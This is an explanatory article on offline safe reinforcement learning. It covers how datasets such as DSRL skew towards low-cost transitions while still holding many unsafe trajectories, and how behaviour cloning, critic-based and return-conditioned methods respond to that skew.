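# Meeting safety constraints in offline reinforcement learning when the data are mostly low-cost

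## Constrained policies learned from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harm or danger, and seeks a policy that earns high reward while keeping its accumulated cost under a limit. Offline safe reinforcement learning trains such a policy only on recorded data. This suits tasks where a failed trial could injure somebody, because the agent tries nothing out during training. However, the policy then depends heavily on the recorded data, and many datasets mostly contain cautious behaviour that earned little reward.

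### The constrained objective

A delivery robot on a city pavement, for example, observes a state at each step (its position, its speed, the people nearby), takes an action (steer, accelerate, brake) and arrives in a next state. It receives a reward for speed towards the address and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it passes too close to a pedestrian. The usual model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a non-negative cost function, and a distribution over starting states.

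One recorded step (state, action, reward, cost, next state) is a transition. The ordered transitions of one episode, here one delivery, form a trajectory $\tau$, with total reward $R(\tau)$ and total cost $C(\tau)$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the standard public collection DSRL, write the problem as

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] \text{ while keeping } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa .$$

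Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories it produces, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 10 near-collisions per delivery and the robot could follow one of three policies. A slow policy has a reward of 40 and a cost of 1, a brisk one has a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and a reckless one has a reward of 95 and a cost of 25. The brisk policy solves the problem because it has the higher reward of the two that meet the limit.

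Many papers discount the sums, multiplying a reward or cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a near-collision 100 steps into the trip counts for only about 0.37, so a discounted limit of 10 is looser than a limit of 10 on the undiscounted count.

### Limits on the average and limits on every step

The objective above restricts the average cost. If 90 deliveries out of 100 have no near-collisions and the other ten have 80 each, the average cost is 8 and the policy meets a budget of 10, even though one trip in ten had eight times that many. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) defines a trajectory as unsafe when its own cost exceeds the budget and a policy as safe when its expected cost is within the budget, so a safe policy can produce unsafe trajectories.

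A stricter version applies the limit to each trajectory separately. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, require $C(\tau)\le\kappa$ with probability one. They prove that a solution exists if the recorded behaviour stays within the limit with probability at least $e^{-\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted divergence from that behaviour. That is about 37% of trajectories at $\epsilon = 1$ and about 5% at $\epsilon = 3$. The solution gives every trajectory over the limit zero probability and shifts probability among the rest towards those with higher reward.

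The hard constraint is the strictest kind. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) defines it as no violation at any time step, whereas a soft constraint has to hold only in expectation over the whole trajectory. Because costs cannot be negative, an average-cost limit of zero is equivalent to a hard constraint, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its objective in that form.

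Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), however, point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that approximation error makes it hard for a cost estimate to equal exactly zero, and that from some states no policy can avoid a violation. Their method predicts the worst future violation instead of the sum of costs. It maximises reward where a violation-free course exists and minimises the violation elsewhere. Hard constraints also rule out more policies than soft ones, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses soft constraints to leave more room to look for reward. Most published results use a limit on average cost, so "safe" in a results table usually means safe on average.

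### What changes when the data are fixed

An offline learner has only the log, so it cannot try out a manoeuvre it is unsure about, as an online learner can. The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. In practice it is often a mixture of several unknown policies, some of which broke the limit. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the central difficulty as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the record.

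Many algorithms use a critic, a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$. The dataset supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the next action $\pi(s')$ comes from the policy being trained, and the dataset may contain nothing similar. The critic still estimates a value for that action, and Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error need not be upward on average, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring action tends to pick overestimates, and each overestimate then enters the target for the step before it. An online agent would try the overrated action and collect data that correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot collect new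 data, so the error remains.

Their experiments show how much this can hurt performance. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm with a critic and a separate policy network, on three kinds of fixed data from a simulated hopping robot: a varied log of one million exploratory steps, one million steps from a trained expert, and the log of a second agent that was learning at the same time. The agent that collected no data of its own always did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, even in the third case, where both used the same algorithm and learned from the same transitions. On the expert data, the value estimates diverged and the agent failed to learn.

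The common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual form, which adds the constraint $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$ to the cost limit, where $D$ measures how much the two policies differ.

The two constraints can conflict. Xu and colleagues argue that a policy that matches a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour will reproduce some of the unsafe actions. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to data on both sides of the cost limit. It calls a dataset conservative if its behaviour policy has less reward and less cost than the best policy within the limit, and tempting if its behaviour policy has more reward than that best policy. Staying close to the data, the usual protection against extrapolation error, therefore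 gives up reward when the data are conservative and breaks the limit when they are tempting.

### Four ways to use the data

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. In the DSRL benchmark, BC-All clones every trajectory, while BC-Safe clones only those whose total cost is within the limit. Neither version needs a critic, so both avoid a critic's extrapolation error. However, BC-Safe loses useful data. If the robot made an excellent delivery and then had twelve near-collisions at a crowded crossing, BC-Safe discards the whole trip, including the good part. Xu and colleagues object for the same reason to any dataset that lacks the unsafe policies' transitions. They would rather "stitch" good segments from safe and unsafe trajectories into a better course of action.

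Q-learning methods can do such stitching because the critic estimates the value of each step from what could follow it, not only from what did. The constrained versions train two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost, and often combine them through a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and $\lambda$ rises while the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. For the delivery robot, when $\lambda$ is 0.5 the reckless policy scores best, with 82.5 against 75 for the brisk one, but it exceeds the cost limit, so $\lambda$ rises. The brisk policy scores best when $\lambda$ is between 1 and about 4.4, and the slow one scores best above that.

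Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, penalises actions unlike those in the data by pushing their predicted cost above the limit, instead of weighting cost against reward. The reward critic then assigns zero value to any next action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and the policy maximises the remaining value.

A third family works with the visitation distribution, the share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, estimate for every recorded pair the ratio

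$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the visitation distribution of the policy sought and $d^{D}$ that of the dataset. A weight of 3 means that the better policy would be in that situation three times as often as the data are. The policy's expected reward and cost become weighted averages over the log, and the algorithm looks for weights that maximise the first while the second respects the limit. It penalises large departures from the dataset and requires the visits to form a possible course through the environment. The policy then follows by behaviour cloning with these weights.

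Lee and colleagues found that limiting the plain cost estimate could still produce violations in the real environment, so COptiDICE limits an upper bound on the cost. The derivation assumes that $d^{D}$ is positive everywhere, because no weight can add a situation that is missing from the data. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its account of the method from the same ratio.

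The fourth family turns the desired outcome into an input. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced its best-known member, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which uses the type of neural network behind language models. Each recorded step is labelled with its reward-to-go and cost-to-go, the total reward and cost from that step to the end of the episode. The network receives these two numbers and the last few states and actions, and learns to predict the recorded action, with a small bonus for keeping its action distribution spread out. In effect, it learns what the behaviour policy did when the rest of the episode produced a given reward and cost.

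At deployment the user chooses the two numbers, say 80 reward and at most 10 cost. If the first step brings 2 reward and 1 cost, the targets become 78 and 9, and this subtraction continues after each step until the episode ends. The user can change the cost limit without retraining. *CORMA* (2026), a method for handling several cost limits at once, describes the same subtraction in its account of CDT.

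A user may request more reward than is possible within the cost limit. If the user asks for 100 reward at a cost of 10 and the best recorded trajectory within that limit earned 80 at a cost of 8, the network could miss the reward or break the limit, and the basic design doesn't determine which. CDT therefore adds relabelled copies of trajectories to the training data. In this example, it would copy the trajectory that earned 80, add 20 to each reward-to-go and 2 to each cost-to-go, and leave the actions unchanged. The network learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe behaviour in the data. When Liu and colleagues removed this step and raised the target reward, the cost rose above the limit.

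The families overlap. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses critics at deployment to check which actions satisfy the cost limit and choose the most rewarding one.

### Classes of transition and uniform sampling

All four families start from recorded transitions, and some kinds are far more common than others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) name three classes in *GAS*, a method in the line of CDT. Conservative transitions have low cost and low reward, aggressive ones have high cost and high reward, and ideal ones have low cost and high reward. Cost and reward here mean cost-to-go and reward-to-go, so a transition in which the robot waits at a kerb can be ideal if a fast and clean delivery follows. The paper sets no numerical boundary between low and high, and it does not name the fourth combination, high cost with low reward.

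Training usually samples transitions uniformly, so the classes appear in training in the same proportions as in the log. If 80% of the robot's transitions are conservative and 2% are ideal, a batch of 256 will contain about 205 conservative transitions and five ideal ones. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that a critic's loss then weights each error by how common such data are, and the estimates may be poor for actions that a different policy would choose. Reweighting changes these proportions by drawing some data more often or giving them more weight in the loss. Fujimoto and colleagues also note that reweighting does not help where the required states and actions are missing altogether, which is a failure of coverage.

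### Scores and the two ways to fail

Tasks differ in their scales of reward and cost, so benchmarks normalise both. For a policy with average reward $R_\pi$ and average cost $C_\pi$, DSRL reports

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

with $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ the lowest and highest rewards observed for the task. Some papers multiply the first figure by 100, and a tiny constant keeps the second defined when the limit is zero. A normalised cost above 1 is a violation. The reward formula varies between papers. GAS divides $R_\pi$ by the highest reward in the dataset and subtracts nothing, so where recorded rewards run from 20 to 100, a policy that earns 80 scores 0.75 by the DSRL formula and 0.80 by the other. Normalised rewards from different papers are not directly comparable.

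Averaging can also hide a violation. The DSRL results average each algorithm's normalised cost over three cost limits, so an algorithm with costs of 1.4, 0.7 and 0.6 would pass with an average of 0.9.

A policy can fail by exceeding the cost limit or by being over-conservative, which means staying far below the limit and giving up reward it could have earned within it. Policies are usually ranked by safety first, so any safe policy ranks above any unsafe one. Safe policies are then ranked by higher reward, and unsafe ones by lower cost. A low normalised cost does not by itself prove that a policy is over-conservative, because in some tasks the most rewarding behaviour also has a low cost. It depends on whether a better policy was available within the limit, as it was for the slow delivery robot.

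Errors in the cost estimate can cause both failures. An error that shifts all reward estimates by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of actions, and a learner needs little more than the ranking. But the cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit, as Lee and colleagues explain. If the cost critic estimates 9 near-collisions for the reckless policy instead of 25, the algorithm accepts that policy. If it estimates 14 for the brisk policy instead of 10, the algorithm accepts only the slow one. In the DSRL experiments, CPQ failed in both directions, with high reward and large violations on some tasks and almost no cost and little reward on others.

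When most transitions in the dataset are conservative, imitation tends to produce an overly conservative policy. The effect on methods with a cost critic is harder to predict, because the data contain few high-cost actions and a critic can overestimate or underestimate the cost of actions it has rarely seen. If it underestimates, the policy will exceed the cost limit even though its training data were mostly cautious.

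## What the datasets contain, counted by transition and by trajectory

DSRL's datasets hold mainly low-cost, low-reward data when counted by single transitions, but many of them hold mainly episodes that break the cost limit when counted by whole trajectories. Both descriptions can be correct, and the result also depends on where the researcher sets the limit.

### The construction of DSRL

Liu and colleagues generated all the data in DSRL with three simulators. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 of the 38 tasks. In its Goal, Button and Push tasks, a simple robot drives to targets, presses buttons or moves a box while avoiding hazards. Its Circle tasks reward moving around a circle and assign a cost for crossing a boundary. Its five velocity tasks reward simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers for speed but assign a cost for exceeding a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym adds eight Run and Circle tasks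 with shorter episodes. The remaining nine tasks use the driving simulator MetaDrive, which assigns a cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

To collect the data, the team trained policies with seven online safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit during training. The trajectories range from cautious ones under strict limits to riskier ones under loose limits. The team kept the randomness of the policies' actions above a minimum, because a policy that became too predictable early on might not adapt when the limit changed. For the driving tasks, the team varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver.

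They then pooled the trajectories for each task and thinned them with a density filter. Each trajectory is a point on a plot of total reward against total cost, and the filter discards some of the points where they are crowded. More than 75,000 trajectories remain across all tasks, ranging from 651 for CarRun to 5,728 for AntCircle.

The filter makes DSRL a poor guide to how common cautious behaviour is in ordinary logs. Suppose the expert policies produced 10,000 nearly identical cautious trajectories and 50 varied reckless ones. The filter would delete most of the cautious trajectories and keep most of the reckless ones, whereas an unfiltered log, such as a delivery company's, would keep all 10,000. If ordinary logs are that repetitive, DSRL understates their share of cautious data.

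### The cluster at low reward and low cost

The main evidence that the data skew towards caution comes from GAS, whose experiments all use DSRL datasets. Liu and colleagues (a different group from the DSRL team) plotted the distribution of reward and cost returns and found that most transitions lie where both are extremely low. They call this data imbalance and respond by sampling a high-reward part of the data more often.

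By the paper's definition of a return, the plot shows reward-to-go and cost-to-go, which differ from both the step's own reward and cost and the trajectory's totals. For example, in a reckless delivery with 25 near-collisions, a harmless step at the start has a cost of 0 and a cost-to-go of 25. A harmless step just before the last near-collision also has a cost of 0, but its cost-to-go is 1. The trajectory's total cost is 25.

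The same reckless policy produced both steps, but only the second would fall in the low-cost region of the GAS plot. The paper gives no percentage for "most" and no count for each task, so the finding shows which way the data are skewed but not by how much.

### Causes in the collection of data

One cause is that people avoid accidents when they collect data. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that risky trial and error is impractical in driving and robot manipulation, so datasets from such work contain few or no unsafe samples. They give reasoning and an example, but no counts from real logs.

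Xue and colleagues give the example of a robot that an outside controller stops whenever it approaches an obstacle. The log records zero cost for this dangerous behaviour because it ends in a state that is still safe, a few steps before the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. They call such states safe but infeasible, because no action can prevent the violation that follows.

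Intervention also shortens dangerous episodes, which lowers their share of transitions. If five careful deliveries last 1,000 steps each and a supervisor stops five reckless ones after 200 steps each, the reckless deliveries make up half of the trajectories but only a sixth of the transitions.

Another cause is that most steps have zero cost, even in high-cost episodes. Liu and colleagues do not report the share of costly steps in DSRL, but they list each dataset's episode length and the highest total cost of any trajectory. If each costly step has a cost of 1, dividing that total by the episode length gives an upper bound on the share of costly steps in a full-length episode.

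| Dataset | Maximum steps per episode | Highest total cost | Upper bound on costly steps | Strictest limit in the DSRL tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| AntVelocity | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 20 |
| CarButton2 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 20 |
| CarCircle2 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 20 |
| CarRun | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10 |
| BallRun | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 |

For the 17 Goal, Button, Push and velocity datasets, the bound lies between 10% and 30%. Xue and colleagues, who use the same 17 tasks, model the cost of a step as 0 or 1. At least 70% of the steps in any full-length episode therefore have zero cost, and the true share is higher where most trajectories have a lower total cost than the worst one. The bound is much higher for the Circle and Run datasets, at up to 80%, so costly steps need not be rare there.

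A step without cost can still have a high cost-to-go, as at the start of the reckless delivery. But when costs are rare, episodes end with long stretches where the cost-to-go is exactly zero. If four costly steps fall at random in a 1,000-step episode, an average of about 200 steps follow the last one.

The behaviour policies are another reason why most transitions have extremely low returns. An algorithm that trains under a cost limit learns to avoid costly actions, and in many tasks this also lowers its reward. In the cost-reward plots of BulletSafetyGym and the velocity tasks, the highest recorded reward rises with total cost. A policy under a strict limit therefore tends to add trajectories that are low in both reward and cost. But training under limits cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts in DSRL trained under many limits. Some of these were evidently loose, since the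 worst trajectories have total costs several times the strictest limit in the benchmark tests.

### The arithmetic of return-to-go

Return-to-go shrinks toward the end of an episode under any policy, so even an aggressive trajectory ends with transitions whose remaining cost and reward are both small.

Suppose three trajectories have 400 steps each and accumulate cost at a constant rate, reaching totals of 10, 20 and 40. All 400 transitions in the first have a cost-to-go of 10 or less, as do the last 200 in the second and the last 100 in the third. So 700 of the 1,200 transitions, or about 58%, have a cost-to-go of 10 or less, but only one of the three trajectories has a total cost of 10 or less. Of those 700 transitions, 300 come from the second and third trajectories.

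| Cut-off | Trajectories with a total cost at or below it | Transitions with a cost-to-go at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 29% |
| 10 | 33% | 58% |
| 20 | 67% | 83% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

In general, a trajectory that accrues cost steadily to a total of $C$ has a share $\min(1, k/C)$ of its transitions with a cost-to-go of $k$ or less. This means that the density filter cannot remove the skew, because it thins whole trajectories. Imagine that it worked perfectly and left total costs spread evenly between 0 and some maximum $M$, with all trajectories equally long. The share of transitions with a cost-to-go of at most $aM$ would then be

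$$a+\int_a^1 \frac{a}{u}\,du = a(1-\ln a).$$

The first term counts the trajectories whose total cost is below $aM$, since all their transitions qualify. The integral counts the final part of every trajectory with a higher total, and $u$ is that total as a fraction of $M$. For $a=0.1$, the lowest tenth of the cost range would contain 10% of the trajectories but 33% of the transitions.

These figures depend on cost accruing steadily. If a trajectory incurs its whole cost at the last step, as in a single crash, every transition has a cost-to-go equal to the total, so transitions don't concentrate at low values. If it incurs the whole cost at the first step, every later transition has a cost-to-go of zero. Reward usually accrues more evenly in these tasks because many of them reward speed or progress at each step, so reward-to-go falls towards the end of most episodes.

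A step can therefore be labeled "conservative" just because it comes near the end of an episode, even in an excellent trajectory. A delivery that steadily earns 80 reward at a cost of 8 has only 8 reward and 0.8 cost left for its last tenth. A fixed boundary between low and high could class those steps as conservative, although the robot is driving as well as before.

The label can also be misleading when a policy takes cost-to-go as an input. In the illustration, the first and third trajectories both have a cost-to-go of 10, but the first has 400 steps left and the third has 100. The first therefore incurs one unit of cost every 40 steps and the third one every 10. A network that receives the cost-to-go but not the number of steps left is trained on both. If it copies the third trajectory from the start of a new 400-step episode, it accumulates a cost of 40 against a limit of 10. The low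 cost-to-go then leads to a violation rather than the excessive caution one might expect.

If the network also receives the remaining time as input, it can distinguish a budget of 10 for 400 steps from a budget of 10 for 100. GAS gives its policy a similar time index, but uses it to compare segments of equal length. It adds shorter windows from the trajectories to the dataset, so that a good stretch in the middle of a trajectory can count separately from what followed it. A window of 100 steps from the middle of a 400-step episode gets the time index 300, as if it were the last 100 steps.

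The time index matters more after this enlargement because short windows have small sums. If every possible window in the three trajectories counts equally, the share with a cost of 10 or less rises from 58% to about 73%. A uniform sample still contains mostly low-cost entries with the time index included, but the network can use the index to distinguish low costs due to short windows from those due to caution. The index adds little where the state already shows how much of the episode is left.

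### Datasets with mostly unsafe trajectories

The datasets look less safe when counted by trajectory than by transition. *Certified Safety Curation* uses a cost budget of 20 for velocity tasks and 25 for navigation tasks, and counts a trajectory as safe if it stays within budget. The share of safe trajectories ranges from 9% to 52% across the datasets, so almost half the trajectories in even the safest dataset exceed the budget.

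Much of this follows from how DSRL was built. The density filter tends to keep total costs evenly spread, and these budgets lie near the bottom of the range. In AntVelocity, where totals run up to 250, a perfectly even spread would put only 8% of trajectories within a budget of 20. Across the paper's 15 main tasks, the same calculation gives safe shares of about 7% to 25%. The highest measured shares are well above that range, which suggests that some datasets still have a disproportionate number of low-cost trajectories after filtering.

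Xue and colleagues also treat the public data as containing many violations. To study learning without unsafe samples, they had to remove all the unsafe data from the 17 datasets, keeping 100 unsafe samples per task to check their cost functions. They argue that earlier methods need many unsafe samples to learn where the safety boundary lies. A researcher who starts from these papers would worry that the benchmark contains too little cautious behavior, the opposite of the concern a reader would take from GAS.

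The two concerns are compatible because an unsafe trajectory can consist almost entirely of harmless steps. A 1,000-step episode with 21 near-collisions and a budget of 20 is unsafe, although 979 of its steps have zero cost. The trajectory count also ignores how far a trajectory exceeds the budget. *Certified Safety Curation* points out that, with a budget of 25, a cost of 26 counts as just as unsafe as a cost of 250.

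The share of costly steps does not determine the share of safe trajectories either. Suppose a log has 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps, and 2% of the steps (2,000) carry a cost of 1. If every trajectory has 20 costly steps, all of them meet a cost limit of 20. If ten trajectories have 200 each and the others have none, 90% meet it. If 95 trajectories have 21 each and five have one each, only 5% do. The average cost per trajectory is 20 in all three cases, so each behaviour policy just meets the limit on average.

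The cost limit can change the description of a dataset as much as the choice between counting transitions and counting trajectories. On PointCircle2, the costliest trajectory has a total cost of 300. *Certified Safety Curation* uses a limit of 25 on this task. GAS sets its limits as percentages of the highest total cost, with 10%, 20% and 30% for its tight tests and 70%, 80% and 90% for its loose ones, so its limits here range from 30 to 270. At 270, only trajectories in the top tenth of the cost range are unsafe. The same dataset can therefore be largely unsafe at a limit of 25 and almost entirely safe at 270.

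An imitator is therefore likely to lose reward at the loose limit and break the constraint at the strict one. Cloning all the data exceeds the limit on most DSRL tasks. Describing the data as "mostly conservative" doesn't indicate which failure is likely unless the description also specifies the cost limit and whether it counts transitions or trajectories.

### Missing measurements and the step from data to policy

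Direct measurements are scarce. Neither the DSRL paper nor GAS reports the share of steps with a non-zero cost or the share of safe trajectories, and the range in *Certified Safety Curation* covers only simulated tasks. Neither these three papers nor the one by Xue and colleagues measures either share in real logs from driving, industry or medicine. Such logs plausibly contain few violations, since operators work to prevent accidents, but this is an inference rather than a measured result.

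Measuring these shares in a real log would first require a definition of cost. A simulator supplies the cost of every step, but a driving log records positions and speeds, so somebody has to decide what distance counts as unsafe. That decision can greatly change the measured share, as experiments by Xue and colleagues show. They asked a language model to write a cost function for one of the Push tasks and tested it on data that the simulator's own rule counts as safe. The first version flagged any hazard within 0.3 metres and any pillar within 0.45 metres, and it labelled 2% of the samples unsafe. The second raised the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres and labelled 40% of the same samples unsafe.

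Some favourable data may also reflect luck. In the Goal, Button and Push tasks, the highest reward does not clearly rise with cost, which Liu and colleagues attribute to random starting positions. If the simulator happens to leave a clear path between the robot and its goal, even an unremarkable policy can finish quickly without any cost. The plot then shows a trajectory with high reward and low cost, and its early transitions count as ideal. A policy that copies those actions when obstacles are in the way may hit something. The trade-off between reward and cost reappeared when the team averaged each expert policy over several episodes instead of plotting single trajectories.

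Even an accurate count of safe and unsafe data is not enough to predict whether the learned policy will be safe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, for example, cloning only safe trajectories still produced policies that went over budget on three of the 20 tasks. One reason is that a clone makes small errors, which can take it into states its training data do not cover. Another is that trajectories just under the budget leave little room for such errors. A count by cost and reward reveals neither problem, because it does not record which states the trajectories visited.

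## Mathematical analysis of learning from skewed data

How a skewed dataset affects the policy depends on the learner's loss function. Behaviour cloning has the simplest loss, and a few lines of algebra give the cloned policy exactly. Other methods add rewards, costs or targets, but the recorded action frequencies still influence most of the policies they produce.

### The cloned policy is the recorded mixture

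Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If training samples all $N$ transitions uniformly, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Now group the transitions by state. Let $d^{D}(s)$ be the share of transitions that start in state $s$, and $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ the share of those in which the recorded action is $a$. The same loss is then

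$$L(\pi)=\sum_s d^{D}(s)\Big[-\sum_a \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The bracket equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi_\beta$ and $\pi$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so the clone takes each action in a given state as often as that action occurs in the log for that state. The loss does not include reward or cost.

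Most logs mix several behaviour policies. Suppose policy $i$ contributed a share $\rho_i$ of the transitions, spends a share $d_i(s)$ of its time in state $s$, and takes action $a$ there with probability $\beta_i(a\mid s)$. The clone is then

$$\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, d_i(s)\,\beta_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_j \rho_j\, d_j(s)}.$$

In each state, the clone weights each policy in proportion to how often that policy visits the state. If a cautious and a brisk delivery policy contributed equally many transitions, but the cautious one spent 10% of its time at kerbs and the brisk one 2%, the clone copies the cautious one at kerbs with a weight of 10/12, or 83%. The robot can therefore be timid at kerbs even though the log is balanced overall.

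The factor $d^{D}(s)$ multiplies the bracket without changing where its minimum lies, so a learner with unlimited capacity would imitate the recorded actions as accurately in rare states as in common ones. A real network shares its parameters across states and makes errors in some of them, and the loss is lower when those errors fall in rare states. Squared error causes a further problem because it trains the network to predict the average recorded action. If half the recorded drivers swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the network steers straight ahead.

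### One decision with three actions

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot makes a single decision, the limit on average cost is 1, and the log contains three actions.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Share of the data | Share after weighting by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 90% | 99.1% |
| Aggressive | 5 | 5 | 8% | 0.06% |
| Ideal | 4 | 1 | 2% | 0.8% |

The clone earns $0.9\times1+0.08\times5+0.02\times4=1.38$ at a cost of $0.08\times5+0.02\times1=0.42$. A policy that always took the ideal action would earn 4 at a cost of 1, so the clone earns about a third of the available reward and uses less than half of the cost limit.

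To suppress the aggressive action, a designer might weight each transition by $e^{-\text{cost}}$. This nearly eliminates the aggressive action, but it also divides the weight of the ideal action by 2.7 and leaves that of the careful action unchanged. The data become more skewed, with the ideal share falling from 2% to about 0.8% and the reward to about 1.03. Deleting all transitions above the limit helps little more, raising the ideal share only to 2.2% and giving a reward of 1.07. The ideal action would need 45 times the careful action's weight to become equally common. Practical weighting schemes therefore also take reward into account.

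Methods with critics do use reward and cost, but they usually keep the policy close to the data. Yao and colleagues write the problem as a search for the policy that minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-\kappa\big)+w\,L(\pi,\pi_\beta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier and $L$ here is a penalty of strength $w$ on departures from the behaviour policy. (Their preprint has a misprint in the Lagrangian, equation 2, with $R$ in the bracket instead of the cost $C$, and the published version repeats it. Taken literally, that equation would limit the reward.)

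If the penalty is the KL divergence of the policy from the recorded frequencies, the solution for a single decision is

$$\pi(a)\propto \pi_\beta(a)\,e^{(r(a)-\lambda c(a))/w}.$$

The policy still includes the recorded share $\pi_\beta(a)$ as a factor. With $w=1$ and perfectly accurate critics, $\lambda$ settles at about 0.59, where the average cost is exactly 1. The policy takes the careful action 67% of the time, the ideal one 16%, and the aggressive one, which has five times the permitted average cost, 17%. It earns 2.16, just over half of what is available.

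This policy uses the whole cost limit, so its normalised cost of 1 does not reveal the lost reward. It relies on aggressive actions because the log has four times as many of them as ideal ones. A smaller $w$ moves the policy towards the ideal action but weakens the protection against extrapolation error.

### Conditioning on a target

Methods such as CDT take the desired reward and cost as inputs. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the policy for a target $z$ is

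$$\pi(a\mid s,z)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)},$$

where $P(z\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy ends up with the returns $z$ after taking action $a$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive this formula for a reward target, and it has the same form for a pair of targets. In the illustration, a request for a reward of 4 and a cost of 1 gives the ideal action a probability of $0.02\times1/0.02=1$. The action's rarity cancels out, and so does the bias towards caution.

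The rarity of ideal transitions matters again when data and model capacity are limited. Liu and colleagues argue in the GAS paper that uniform sampling makes conditional models learn mostly from conservative transitions and under-represent ideal ones. This can happen because errors on rare requests add little to the training loss. Suppose the network responds to the request for (4, 1) with the ideal action only 10% of the time and the careful one otherwise. This adds $0.02\times\ln 10$, or about 0.046, to the loss, but the reward for that request falls from 4 to 1.3. A small improvement on the careful 90% of the data could offset that increase in loss.

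Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error. Let $\pi_z$ be the policy given by the formula, $\hat\pi_z$ the trained one, and $J$ the expected total reward, with the reward of each step between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi_z)-J(\hat\pi_z)\le \frac{C_f}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2\ell}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest probability of the target in the data at any state, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\ell$ is the average error of the trained network, measured by KL divergence. The factor $C_f$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often $\pi_z$ visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. For the same guarantee, $\ell$ must be 625 times smaller for a target with a 2% share than for one with a 50% share.

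Trajectories that meet a target for the whole episode can be much rarer than good transitions. If an excellent delivery requires three ideal decisions in a row, and each appears independently in 2% of logged trajectories, only eight trajectories in a million contain all three. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with episode length, even in a deterministic environment. A critic avoids this particular problem because it can combine good transitions from different trajectories.

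They also tested the effect with random walks of a simulated point on a plane, scoring the same walks with three reward functions. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal. Few or no recorded walks had a positive total reward, and the conditioned policies never learned to earn one. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, so that many walks carried useful information, the same methods did well.

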